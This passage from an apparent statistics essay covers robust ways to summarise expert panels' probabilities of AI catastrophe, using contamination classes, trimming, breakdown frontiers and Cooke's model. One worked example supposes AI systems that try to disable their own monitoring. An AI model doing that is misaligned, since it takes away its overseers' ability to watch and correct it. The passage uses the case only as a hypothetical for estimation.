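Dividing and multiplying the odds by 4 gives a range of 0.02% to 0.32% around LEAP's median of 0.08%, and 1.3% to 17.4% around the invented panel's 5%. The idea goes back to DeRoberts and Hartigan (1981), who studied priors that lie between a lower and an upper measure. For a yes-or-no event, the analyst can be thought of as giving one weight to catastrophe and another to its absence, each of which might be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. At worst, one weight is too high and the other too low, and the odds are wrong by a factor of 4.

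Unlike contamination, the odds-ratio class treats high and low errors alike, which suits a panel whose answers run as far below the median as above it. Its weakness is that c has no counterpart in a survey, whereas ε corresponds to k bad answers out of n. If an analyst chooses c to match the panel, it only restates the spread of the answers. For example, reaching down to 0.5%, the lower end of the 2-trimmed range, requires a c of about 10.5, which gives a range of 0.5% to 35.5%. The class also fails if the median is exactly 0, since every multiple of zero odds is zero, while contamination would still give a range from 0 to ε.

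#### Geometric contamination

Instead of averaging probabilities, the analyst can multiply powers of them. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, credit Gelfand and Dey with first studying this geometric class in robust Bayesian analysis, in 1991. Its members are proportional to the central distribution raised to the power 1 − ε, times the contaminating one raised to the power ε. For a yes-or-no event, this is a weighted geometric mean of odds:

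$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

If q can take any value, the resulting odds fall to zero as q approaches 0 and grow without limit as q approaches 100%, however small ε is. The unrestricted class is therefore vacuous, with a range of 0 to 100%.

The geometric class is usable only with a limit on q. If the analyst uses the invented panel's raw range as that limit and an ε of 10%, the resulting range is 1.7% to 10.1%. Changing the top answer from 99% to 30% lowers the upper end to 6.1%, and changing the bottom answer from one in a million to one in 100 billion lowers the lower end to 0.56%. The second change would make no visible difference to an ordinary contamination range. The same contrast appears in Al-Labadi and colleagues' formulas for small ε. The sensitivity of the ordinary class depends on how much the ratio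 of the contaminating to the central distribution varies, while the sensitivity of the geometric class depends on how much the logarithm of that ratio varies. Very high ratios therefore dominate the first, and ratios close to zero can dominate the second.

| Class | Median 5%, ε = 10% | Median 0.08%, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, any q | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.076% to 5.08% |
| Total variation | 0 to 15% | 0 to 5.08% |
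| Error proportional to the smaller probability | 4.5% to 5.5% | 0.076% to 0.084% |
| Odds ratio, factor of 4 (no ε) | 1.3% to 17.4% | 0.02% to 0.32% |
| Geometric contamination, any q | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Ordinary contamination is easiest to interpret when the median is a few per cent or more. The odds-ratio class is better for much smaller medians, provided the analyst can say where the factor came from.

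### Updating the range on evidence

To update a convex set of distributions, it is enough to apply Bayes' rule to its extreme points and take the convex hull of the results, as Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, explains. For one event, the extreme points are the two ends of the range. Suppose that a discovery is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one:

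| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 4.5% | 4.5 to 95.5 | 13.5 to 95.5 | 12.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5 to 95 | 15 to 95 | 13.6% |
| Upper end | 14.5% | 14.5 to 85.5 | 43.5 to 85.5 | 33.7% |

The range has widened from 10 points to 21. An analyst who updated only the median and drew a new range around it with the same ε would get 12.3% to 22.3%, and the upper end would be too low. The share ε changes when evidence arrives. The upper end started as nine parts median and one part certainty that catastrophe is coming. The discovery was more likely under that certainty than under the median, so the certainty's share grows from 10% to 23%. The lower end mixes in certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The discovery was less likely under that certainty, so its share shrinks to 9%, and no single value of ε describes the updated range.

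Building a new range with the old ε would make sense if the analyst surveyed the panel again after the discovery and worried about errors in the new answers. In that case, ε would measure the unreliability of the second survey.

An odds-ratio class avoids the difficulty, because evidence multiplies all the odds by the same number. The factor-of-4 range of 1.3%–17.4% becomes 3.8%–38.7%, and updating the median first and then applying the factor gives the same range. The two classes differ most for rare events. Evidence that is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not raises LEAP's 0.08% to 0.8%, the odds-ratio range to 0.2%–3.1% and the contamination range to 0.75%–35%. Most of that 35% comes from the share the analyst assigned to certain catastrophe.

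With enough evidence, the two ends of a contamination range come together. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves a range of 4.5%–14.5% to 97.9%–99.4%. This is an advantage over a raw range that contains answers of 0 or 100%, which evidence cannot move. If the median is positive and ε is below 100%, neither end of the contamination range can be 0, and neither can be 100% unless the median is.

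All of this assumes that everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. Suppose some people think a discovery is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming, while others think it is three times as probable if catastrophe isn't coming. The lowest updated figure is then 1.5% and the highest 33.7%, so the new range contains the whole old range, and the evidence has made the panel's position vaguer. Statisticians call this dilation. It can't happen to a single event's range when everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio, because both ends then move in the same direction. Dilation is a real possibility in disputes over AI, where the same incident can look like a warning to one expert and a successful safety test to another.

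### Unknown quantities on a continuous scale

Some questions about AI risk concern a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. Suppose that θ is the share of newly trained AI systems that would try to disable their own monitoring. A developer tests 20 systems, and none of them tries to. The analyst wants to know the probability that θ is still above 10%.

Huber's bounds answer this for a contaminated prior. Let π₀ be the central prior for θ and x the data. The likelihood L(θ) is the probability of x if the true value is θ, and m₀ is the average of L(θ) under π₀, so it is the probability that the central prior gave to the data in advance. Let A be the set of values in question, here all values above 10%, and P₀(A | x) the probability of A after updating π₀ on the data. Finally, write L_A for the highest value that the likelihood reaches or approaches inside A, and L_B for the highest outside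 it. In the form that Sprungk gives, rearranged slightly, the bounds are

$$\underline{P}(A \mid x) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0\,P_0(A \mid x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon L_B}, \qquad \overline{P}(A \mid x) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0\,P_0(A \mid x) + \varepsilon L_A}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon L_A}.$$

The likelihood is (1 − θ)²⁰. If all values of θ from 0 to 100% are equally likely under the central prior, m₀ is 1/21 and P₀(A | x) is 0.9²¹, or 10.9%. The best-fitting value inside A is just above 10%, so L_A is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. The best-fitting value outside A is 0, so L_B is 1. With an ε of 10%, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 10% lies between 3.3% and 30.6%.

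When θ has only two values, catastrophe and no catastrophe, these formulas reproduce the yes-or-no result. With likelihoods in the ratio 3 to 1 and a central estimate of 5%, they again give 12.4% and 33.7%.

#### Why Berger and Berliner restrict the contaminations

The upper bound of 30.6% requires a dissenter who puts all their weight on a value of θ barely above 10%, and the lower bound requires one who is sure that θ is exactly 0. Nobody on a real panel would hold the first opinion. That value enters the formula only after the data are known, because it is the member of A that fits them best.

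Berger and Berliner therefore considered narrower classes as well as the class of all contaminations. One contains only symmetric contaminating distributions with a single peak. Another contains every contamination that leaves the whole mixture with a single peak. Neither class allows a spike of weight far from the main peak, because it would create a second peak. Sivaganesan used the second class with the peak's position fixed, and also capped the peak's height so that the whole share ε couldn't pile up there.

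Restricting the contamination to single-peaked mixtures can narrow the range considerably. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, the unknown quantity θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and a measurement with variance 1 comes out at 1. The central prior then gives an interval that contains θ with 95% probability. With single-peaked mixtures and an ε of 10%, that probability varies only between 94.5% and 95.1%. Huber's formulas, which allow every contamination, give 86.2% to 95.9%. For a surprising measurement of 3, even the single-peaked mixtures give 86.1% to 96.3%, because the data fall where the prior has little weight and its exact shape matters more. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out similar ranges for the mean and variance of θ.

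Priors that agree in the middle can differ in the tails. Ruggeri repeats an example of Berger's in which a normal prior and a heavier-tailed Cauchy prior have the same median and quartiles, but after a measurement of 10, the estimate of θ is 6.9 under the normal and 9.8 under the Cauchy. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, concluded that ε should be larger in the tails than in the body, and suggested starting with 0.4 in the tails and 0.1 in the body. Their example held fixed the prior probabilities of the middle and the two tails. For a measurement at the centre, the probability of a hypothesis varied by 21 points with an ε of 0.2 everywhere, but by only 13 with an ε of 0.5 in the tails and none in the body.

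None of this helps directly with a single yes-or-no event. A distribution over two outcomes has no shape to restrict, and Moreno and colleagues proved that ε must be the same everywhere if any contamination is allowed. The closest equivalent is a cap on q, so a cap was the natural fix for LEAP's rare event.

#### Brittleness

Results on what their discoverers call brittleness seem to threaten the whole approach. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) consider someone who wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and who has settled opinions only about the mean, the average square, the average cube and so on, up to any finite number of such quantities. The class contains every prior that agrees with those opinions. They proved that if the measurements are fine enough,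 the estimate after seeing the data can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on which prior in the class one uses, and that collecting more data doesn't help.

They show how this can happen with two nearly identical models. The second differs from the first only in a very narrow interval around the measured value, where it makes the data almost impossible unless the parameter is near one extreme. The models would match for practically every other measurement, but the data fell in that interval, so the first model gives an estimate of one half and the second an estimate close to one.

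The panel's range doesn't have this problem. Owhadi and colleagues themselves note that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone who draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row should be about 91% sure of having the odd coin, and small mistakes about the number of coins or their fairness barely change that figure. The panel's question also has a finite number of outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and a contaminated median with an agreed likelihood ratio can move only as far as the table above shows.

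The results do matter if the likelihood ratio comes from a detailed statistical model. Sprungk traces the instability to how the brittleness theorems measure the closeness of two models. They compare the models' predictions across all the data that might have appeared, so two models can count as close and still disagree completely about the data that did appear. Contaminating the prior leaves the likelihood unchanged, so it doesn't cover this error. Two experts could share a median of 5% and an ε of 10%, fit almost indistinguishable models to finely measured records of AI incidents, and end up with very different probabilities. An analyst updating a panel's range would do better with coarse evidence, such as whether a particular kind of incident happened at all, and with likelihood ratios that the experts give directly.

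## Testing how many bad answers a conclusion can survive

Trimming requires choosing k and epsilon-contamination requires choosing ε, but analysts rarely have enough evidence to fix either number precisely. In a sensitivity analysis, they instead try a series of values and note where the conclusion fails. If it fails only at implausible values, the exact choice doesn't matter much.

### Leaving out respondents

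The simplest version is leave-one-out analysis. The analyst removes one respondent, recalculates the summary from the remaining answers, puts the respondent back and removes the next one. For the invented panel this takes eleven recalculations, and nine of them leave the raw range unchanged. The mean changes every time. Removing an answer x from a panel of n shifts it by

$$\frac{\text{mean} - x}{n-1}.$$

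Removing one answer from the invented panel gives a mean between 7.7% and 17.6%, depending on the answer. The median falls to 3.5% if you remove any one of the five answers above it and rises to 6.5% if you remove any one of the five below it.

Leave-one-out analysis can miss extreme answers that come in pairs. If the respondent at 30% had answered 99%, as another respondent did, removing either one would leave the upper end of the raw range at 99%, and the range would look more robust than it is. The analyst should therefore also remove every pair in turn, then every group of three, and so on. *ANDURIL*, Leontaris and Morales-Nápoles's software toolbox for combining expert judgments, can leave out k experts at a time.

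| Respondents removed | Possible groups | Lower end of raw range | Upper end of raw range | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.0001% to 0.1% | 30% to 99% | 7.7% to 17.6% | 3.5% to 6.5% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.0001% to 0.5% | 20% to 99% | 5.2% to 19.5% | 2% to 8% |
| 3 | 165 | 0.0001% to 1% | 10% to 99% | 3.3% to 21.9% | 1.5% to 9% |
| 4 | 330 | 0.0001% to 2% | 8% to 99% | 2.4% to 24.9% | 1% to 10% |

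For these summaries, removing the k highest or the k lowest answers always gives the most extreme results, so there is no need to check all 330 groups of four. The calculation is just as easy for a survey of 1,321 people.

A plot makes the results easier to read, with k on the horizontal axis and the lowest and highest values of each summary on the vertical axis. The lines move in steps, and a large step shows that the result depends on one person. The largest step here is the fall in the upper end from 99% to 30% when k goes from 0 to 1. For a contamination range, the analyst plots the ends against ε instead. Around a median of 5%, the ends form two straight lines that both start at 5% and reach 0% and 100% when ε is 100%.

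The size of a change in a summary matters less than whether it would change the reader's decision. *Cost-effectiveness of treatment sequences following first-line rituximab in relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis*, a Norwegian study, relied partly on expert estimates. Leaving out one expert changed the pooled figure by less than 10% on five questions and by 16% to 24% on three others, and the most influential expert differed among those three. The ranking of the treatments stayed the same when the researchers put the largest changes into their cost model.

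*Translating Sustainable Development Goals into Veterinary Action* ranked possible actions using ratings from five experts. Randomly changing the criteria weights by up to 30% never displaced the top action, but leaving out one particular expert did. Testing only the weights would have made the ranking look robust.

### What the answers still reveal about the sound ones

Suppose an analyst knows that at most a share λ of the answers is unsound, but not which ones. Horowitz and Manski (1995) argue in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* that the data then can't determine the mean or median of the sound answers, but can often confine it to an interval. They recommend reporting that interval instead of a single robust estimate.

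To derive the interval for a quantile, let F(t) be the share of all answers at or below t, and let Q(u) be the lowest answer t for which F(t) is at least u. The sound answers make up a share 1 − λ of the panel. If every answer at or below t is sound, the sound answers there make up F(t) of the panel. If all the unsound answers are at or below t, the sound ones there make up only F(t) − λ. Dividing by 1 − λ gives limits on the share of sound answers at or below t:

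$$\frac{F(t)-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\le\; F_{\text{sound}}(t) \;\le\; \frac{F(t)}{1-\lambda}.$$

The α-quantile of the sound answers is the lowest t at which F_sound(t) reaches α. It can't reach α while F(t) is below α(1 − λ), and it must have done so once F(t) is at least α(1 − λ) + λ. The quantile therefore satisfies

$$Q\big(\alpha(1-\lambda)\big) \;\le\; q_{\text{sound}}(\alpha) \;\le\; Q\big(\alpha(1-\lambda)+\lambda\big).$$

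For the median, α is one half. If two of the invented panel's eleven answers are unsound, λ is 2/11 and the bounds are Q(0.41) and Q(0.59), the fifth and seventh answers, which are 2% and 8%, as in the table above. With one unsound answer, the formula gives 2% to 5%, because it uses the fifth of the ten sound answers as their median. Averaging the two middle answers of the ten, as most people do, gives 3.5% to 6.5%.

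The mean of the sound answers is lowest if the unsound answers are the highest ones, and highest if they are the lowest ones:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\int_0^{1-\lambda} Q(u)\,du \;\le\; \text{mean}_{\text{sound}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\int_\lambda^{1} Q(u)\,du.$$

If one of the eleven answers is unsound, the mean of the other ten is between 7.7% and 17.6%. Narrowing this interval requires more information, because each end is the correct mean for some choice of the unsound answer.

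If α and λ are both one half, the quantile formula's bounds are the 25% and 75% quantiles, which enclose the "middle half" that many surveys report. So even if half of a survey's answers were unsound, the median of the sound ones would still lie in that range. For the 2026 summit attendees, the range was 14% to 50%.

#### Whether errors depend on opinions

These bounds describe the people who gave sound answers. A reader may instead want to know what the whole panel would have answered if nobody had made a mistake. Horowitz and Manski distinguish two cases.

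In contaminated sampling, whether people make errors doesn't depend on their opinions. The sound answers then represent everyone's opinions, and the bounds above apply unchanged. In corrupted sampling, errors may depend on opinions. For example, people who find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd may read the question less carefully. The true opinions of those who made mistakes could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so the quantile bounds widen to Q(α − λ) and Q(α + λ). For the mean, the analyst multiplies both of the earlier bounds by 1 − λ, then adds λ × 100% to the upper one.

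| One unsound answer among eleven | Contaminated sampling | Corrupted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% to 17.6% | 7.0% to 25.1% |
| Median | 3.5% to 6.5% | 2% to 8% |
| Share of people who would answer 10% or more | 30% to 40% | 27% to 45% |

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the article, applies the method to 1989 household incomes in the United States. The Census Bureau failed to interview 4.5% of the households in its survey, and at most another 7.6% gave incomplete answers. The Bureau filled the gaps with its own estimates, so λ was 12.1%. According to the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If the Bureau's estimates could be wrong in any way, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6% for households that reported their incomes, and between 39.4% and 63.6% for all households.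 The median income of all households was between about $22,000 and $37,000.

In that case, λ came from the Bureau's records. Someone running an AI survey can't count misreadings so directly. Horowitz and Manski also quote a standard textbook on robust statistics, which describes gross errors in 1% to 10% of routine data as typical. It is unknown whether that holds for questions about extinction, which are harder to answer than routine ones.

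An analyst who reports only the median still makes an assumption about λ, even without stating a value for it, because choosing a robust summary presupposes that errors are fairly rare. Horowitz and Manski argue that without a limit on λ, nobody can tell how far the reported median might be from the median of the sound answers.

### Bad respondents and a bad central estimate

Horowitz and Manski's method and epsilon-contamination of a central estimate use the same kind of mixture but apply it differently. Horowitz and Manski treat the collected answers as a mixture of sound and unsound ones, and work back to the sound ones. In epsilon-contamination, the analyst starts from a probability, such as the panel's median, and mixes other probabilities into it.

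The results differ even when λ and ε are equal. With λ at 1/11, the median of the sound answers lies between 3.5% and 6.5%. This is the range for the middle careful expert's view if one of the eleven answers may be worthless. With ε at 1/11, the contamination range around the median runs from 4.5% to 13.6%. This shows how far the probability could move if an entirely unknown view deserves an eleventh of the weight.

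If the analyst phones all eleven respondents and confirms that each meant what they wrote, the first interval shrinks to exactly 5%, because no unsound answers remain. The second doesn't have to change, since careful experts can still be wrong about AI. Which interval a minister needs therefore depends on whether they doubt the survey (the first) or the experts (the second).

The bounds on the mean under corrupted sampling combine the two ideas by mixing the mean of the sound answers with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1.

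### From a breakdown point to a breakdown frontier

The breakdown point defined earlier shows, before the survey, how many bad answers could ruin an ordinary summary. Horowitz and Manski define an identification breakdown point for use once the answers are in. It is the largest λ at which the bounds stay clear of the limits of what is possible. For the median, it is one half under corrupted sampling and 1 under contaminated sampling, because the bounds then never go beyond the answers that people gave. For the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, it is 4/11, because four people gave such answers and all four might be unsound.

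Before the survey, one unsound answer could have put the upper end of the raw range anywhere up to 100%. Now that the eleven answers are known, the possibilities are narrower. If only one answer is unsound, the highest sound answer is 30% if the unsound one is the 99% answer, and 99% otherwise.

Bounds that stay clear of the limits, such as 0.1% to 99%, may still be too wide to use. The economist Jörg Stoye noted that one can define a breakdown point for any claim, for example that a probability exceeds 1%. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extended this to several assumptions at once. They start with a conclusion and find the weakest assumptions that still support it. With two assumptions that can each fail by degrees, the weakest combinations form a curve called the breakdown frontier. The conclusion follows from the data on one side of the curve, and the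 evidence is inconclusive on the other, though the conclusion may still be true there.

Their example is the effect of child soldiering on wages in northern Uganda. The usual estimate assumes that chance decided who became a child soldier, and that the experience would not change a person's place in the wage ranking. The conclusions survived fairly large failures of the second assumption if the first held exactly, but became much more sensitive to both once the first failed even slightly.

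#### Does the lower end exceed 1%?

Suppose a minister will act only if the lower end of the reported range is above 1%. The 3-trimmed range starts at exactly 1% and the 4-trimmed range at 2%, so the trimmed range meets that condition only if k is at least 4, which means discarding at least eight of the eleven answers.

Even then, the trimmed range wouldn't show that every sound respondent is above 1%, because that would require all four of the lowest answers to be unsound. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that all four are is about 1 in 160,000. It would be much higher if the four respondents had made the same mistake, such as answering about the next ten years.

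Epsilon-contamination seems to give far stronger support. With a median of 5%, the lower end of the range is (1 − ε) × 5%, which is above 1% for every ε below 80%. An analyst could report that the conclusion holds even if some other view gets three quarters of the weight.

This is misleading because the calculation assumes the 5% central estimate is right. Four of the eleven experts answered 1% or less, so the main risk to the conclusion is that this estimate is too high. Raising ε barely tests for that, because it lowers the estimate so little.

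A fairer test also varies the centre. The analyst allows for up to k unsound answers, finds the lowest and highest medians that the sound answers could have, and builds a contamination range around each. The table gives the resulting breakdown frontier for the minister's conclusion and for a second conclusion, that the upper end of the range is below 20%.

| Unsound answers allowed | Median of the sound answers | Lower end above 1% if ε is below | Upper end below 20% if ε is below |
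|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3.5% to 6.5% | 71% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 2% to 8% | 50% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% to 9% | 33% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 1% to 10% | fails for every ε | 11.1% |

The first conclusion is sensitive to unsound answers. With four of them, it fails even if ε is zero. If the true opinions of the people who made mistakes could be anything, as in corrupted sampling, the limit on ε falls to 50% with one unsound answer, and the conclusion fails altogether with two.

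The second conclusion hardly depends on k, because ε mostly determines the upper end of a contamination range. Better follow-up interviews would do little to settle that conclusion. The minister would have to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the whole panel is wrong.

If the minister needs both conclusions to hold, the smaller limit in each row applies. With up to three unsound answers, the range stays between 1% and 20% as long as ε is below about 12%. With four, no value of ε keeps it there. When the respondents are a sample from a larger population, the frontier is an estimate, so Masten and Poirier add a lower confidence band to keep readers from judging a conclusion robust because of a lucky sample.

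### Dropping experts in Cooke's Classical Model

Leave-one-out analysis is already routine in Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median, and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall outside the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles about once in ten questions.

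In the scoring method that Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, an expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose stated chances were correct would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified version that counts only how often the true value falls outside the expert's outer figures, three misses in ten questions give a score of 0.07, and five give 0.002. The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow intervals. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score.

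This often gives one expert all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens (2008) reviewed and in 13 or 15 of the 33 later studies in Colson and Cooke's review, depending on the version of the method. Colson and Cooke say the usual reason is that adding anyone else would only dilute the best expert's forecast. An analyst would still want to know what happens if that expert drops out.

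Cooke and Goossens analyze a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts who forecast office rents in Dutch cities. The first manager received all the weight, and the combined forecast had an accuracy score of 0.33.

| Expert left out | Expert's own accuracy score | Expert's weight | Combined score without the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | 0.33 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Manager 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.74 |
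| Manager 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.33 |

Removing the first manager changed the combined forecast about as much as the largest difference between any single expert and the panel's equal-weight average. Removing the second manager more than doubled the score, although that manager had no weight. The first and third managers together would have outscored the first alone, but the method can't give the third manager weight while the more accurate second manager has none. An analyst who removed only experts with positive weight would have missed this effect.

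The choice of test questions can affect the combined forecast as much as the choice of experts. Leaving out one question at a time changed the forecast substantially in eight of 16 cases, because the second manager's accuracy then fell below the third's.

Removing one expert affects larger panels less. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, De Nooy (2025) removed each expert in turn from 49 studies with 4 to 48 experts each. The accuracy score of the combined forecast barely changed in panels of 21 or more when experts were weighted by performance, and in panels of 32 or more when they were weighted equally. Equal weights may be less stable because removing any expert changes the average, whereas performance weighting gives some experts no weight, and removing them often changes nothing.

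These thresholds are rough. Few of the studies had that many experts, and a stable accuracy score doesn't guarantee a stable forecast, because two quite different forecasts can score equally well. The invented panel's eleven respondents fall well short of both thresholds, so an analyst should expect losing one to affect the result.

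## Whether discarding extreme answers makes estimates more accurate

Removing the second portfolio manager more than doubled the accuracy score of Cooke and Goossens's rent panel. That check was possible only because the true rents became known. Nobody can score a panel on AI catastrophe the same way, so evidence on whether discarding extreme answers helps has to come from other questions. Researchers have tested the practice on economic forecasts and groups of neural networks, and a record of forecasts about AI progress now exists too.

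Trimming has a better record on averages than on ranges, and the two have different standards. A pooled average is accurate if it is close to the truth and its stated uncertainty is correct. A range is good if it contains the truth and is still narrow enough to use.

### Averages of economic forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so their 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. An underconfident forecaster's intervals are too wide and contain it more often, while an overconfident forecaster's are too narrow and contain it less often.

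Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, started from a known weakness of the linear pool. It becomes underconfident as the forecasters' best guesses spread out. Suppose several people each give a best guess for some quantity and a variance around it. Let v be the average variance they state, e the average squared error they actually make, and s² the variance of their best guesses around the group's mean guess. Then

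$$\text{variance the pool states} = v + s^2, \qquad \text{squared error of the mean guess} = e - s^2.$$

The second formula holds because the individual squared errors average to the squared error of the mean guess plus s². The pool therefore overstates its squared error by v − e + 2s². If the forecasters are individually calibrated, v equals e and the overstatement is 2s².

For example, suppose five economists forecast inflation at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, each with a stated variance of 4. The variance of their guesses is 2, so the pooled forecast has a variance of 6. If the economists are calibrated and usually disagree this much, the mean guess has an average squared error of only 2.

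| Guesses removed | Variance of the remaining guesses | Variance the pool states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| 1% and 5% (exterior trimming) | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| 3% (interior trimming) | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Exterior trimming correctly lowers the stated variance, but not below 4, the variance each economist states alone. The mean guess is 3% in every row, so trimming improves only the stated uncertainty.

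Interior trimming, which removes the middle forecasts, suits people who are overconfident and think alike. Suppose five economists guess 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%, each states a variance of 1, and their squared errors average 4. The pooled forecast has a variance of 1.5, but the mean guess has an average squared error of 3.5. Removing the middle guess raises the pooled variance to about 1.6, and keeping only the two outermost guesses raises it to 2. That is still well below 3.5, because the guesses of people who think alike differ too little for trimming to add much variance.

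Exterior trimming helps when 2s² is larger than e − v, and interior trimming helps when it is smaller. An analyst therefore needs to know how far the forecasters' past errors exceeded the uncertainty they stated. The Darden School of Business explains in *Too Many Expert Opinions in the Bunch* that diverse opinions can help the average point forecast and hurt the probability forecast. This is because s² lowers the error of the mean guess but raises the pool's stated variance.

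Jose and colleagues tested trimming on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for different ranges of inflation and growth. They found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool, which averages all the forecasts. They proposed two versions of trimming. One removes the people with the lowest and highest mean forecasts. The other takes each possible value of the quantity and removes the lowest and highest probabilities that the true figure will fall at or below it.

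In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* (2017), the same three researchers extended their analysis to forecasters who are overconfident and have also read too much into their own data. In their model, intervals from the mean of the probability forecasts contain the true value too often, and those from the median too rarely. They recommend a trimmed average because it lies between the two. They tested it on random forests, a machine-learning method that averages hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Trimming significantly improved the forests' accuracy on several data sets.

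A random forest is close to the ideal case for trimming. All the trees learn from the same data, so a tree's forecast is usually extreme because of the resample it was trained on. An expert's answer may be extreme because they read the question carelessly, but also because they know something the rest of the panel doesn't.

### One event that has not happened

For a yes-or-no event, the second version of Jose and colleagues' method is the ordinary trimmed mean. Removing one answer from each end of the invented panel lowers its average from 16.0% to 8.5%, and removing two lowers it to 6.6%. The estimate itself changes here, unlike in the inflation example, because the panel's answers are so lopsided.

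Whether the trimmed mean of 8.5% is more accurate than 16.0% depends on the right probability. Under the usual squared-error score, the trimmed mean does better on average if that probability is below 12.2%, halfway between the two figures, and worse if it is above. Waiting for the outcome won't settle this. The trimmed mean implies a 91.5% chance of no catastrophe by the deadline, and the other figure implies 84.0%, so if none happens, the evidence favours the trimmed mean by a factor of only 1.09. It would take 36 independent questions like this one, all ending without a catastrophe, to favour it by 20 to 1.

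Researchers can test which kind of trimming works for inflation surveys because a new inflation result comes out every year, but AI panels have no past results to test against. Most surveys on catastrophe also collect only one probability per person, with no stated variance.

The remaining judgement is how much weight to give outliers. Someone who saw a 1 in 11 chance that the respondent at 99% is right, and otherwise trusted the average of the other ten, would arrive at the untrimmed mean of 16%. Trimming sets that chance to zero. The seismic committee's approach is a compromise that gives a lone view the weight it has in the wider community. With a weight of 1/100, it gives 8.6%, almost the same as trimming one answer from each end. The choice between these two methods hardly matters for an average here, but it matters a great deal for a range.

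### Disagreement as a warning in neural networks

Machine-learning researchers can test ranges directly, because they can build a panel of models and ask it thousands of questions with known answers. *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification* (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) introduced credal ensembling, in which the analyst trains a group of networks for the same task and averages their predictions. The analyst then drops a total share α of the networks, those whose predictions lie farthest from the average, and takes the convex hull of the remaining predictions. Because the method trims by distance, it lacks the guarantee that rank trimming has.

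*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* reports what happens as α rises, using groups of 20 networks. One test measured how well disagreement among networks identifies unfamiliar images. The networks learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and then saw images from five other collections, including house numbers and clothing. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image produces more disagreement than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

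Other tests measured coverage, the share of cases in which the set contained the correct distribution. The researchers took that distribution from the labels many human annotators gave to the same item. One data set contains sentence pairs with three possible labels, and the other contains medical scans with two.

| Share dropped (α) | Networks left | Unfamiliar-image score (average of five) | Coverage, sentence pairs | Average width, sentence pairs | Coverage, scans | Average width, scans |
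|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.924 | 30% | 39 points | 33% | 39 points |
| 20% | 16 | 0.920 | 17% | 23 points | 18% | 21 points |
| 40% | 12 | 0.917 | 10% | 17 points | 12% | 16 points |
| 80% | 4 | 0.907 | 1% | 6 points | 5% | 5 points |
| 95% | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping every network gave the best score on all five collections of unfamiliar images. Each further cut lowered the score, but dropping 40% of the networks reduced it by less than one point in a hundred. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contained the right answer, fell much more. Dropping a fifth of the networks nearly halved it, and it fell somewhat faster than width. The scans are the closest match to a panel on a yes-or-no event, since they have two possible labels.

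The full set also did badly, missing the right distribution about two times in three. Networks trained the same way on the same data can all be wrong together, and experts who have read the same arguments might be too.

All 20 networks give nearly the same answer on a photograph much like the ones they trained on, so dropping the networks farthest from the average changes little. On an unfamiliar image they have to extrapolate, and they do so differently, which is why disagreement identifies unfamiliar images. The networks farthest from the average contribute most to that disagreement, so removing them makes an unfamiliar image harder to tell from a familiar one.

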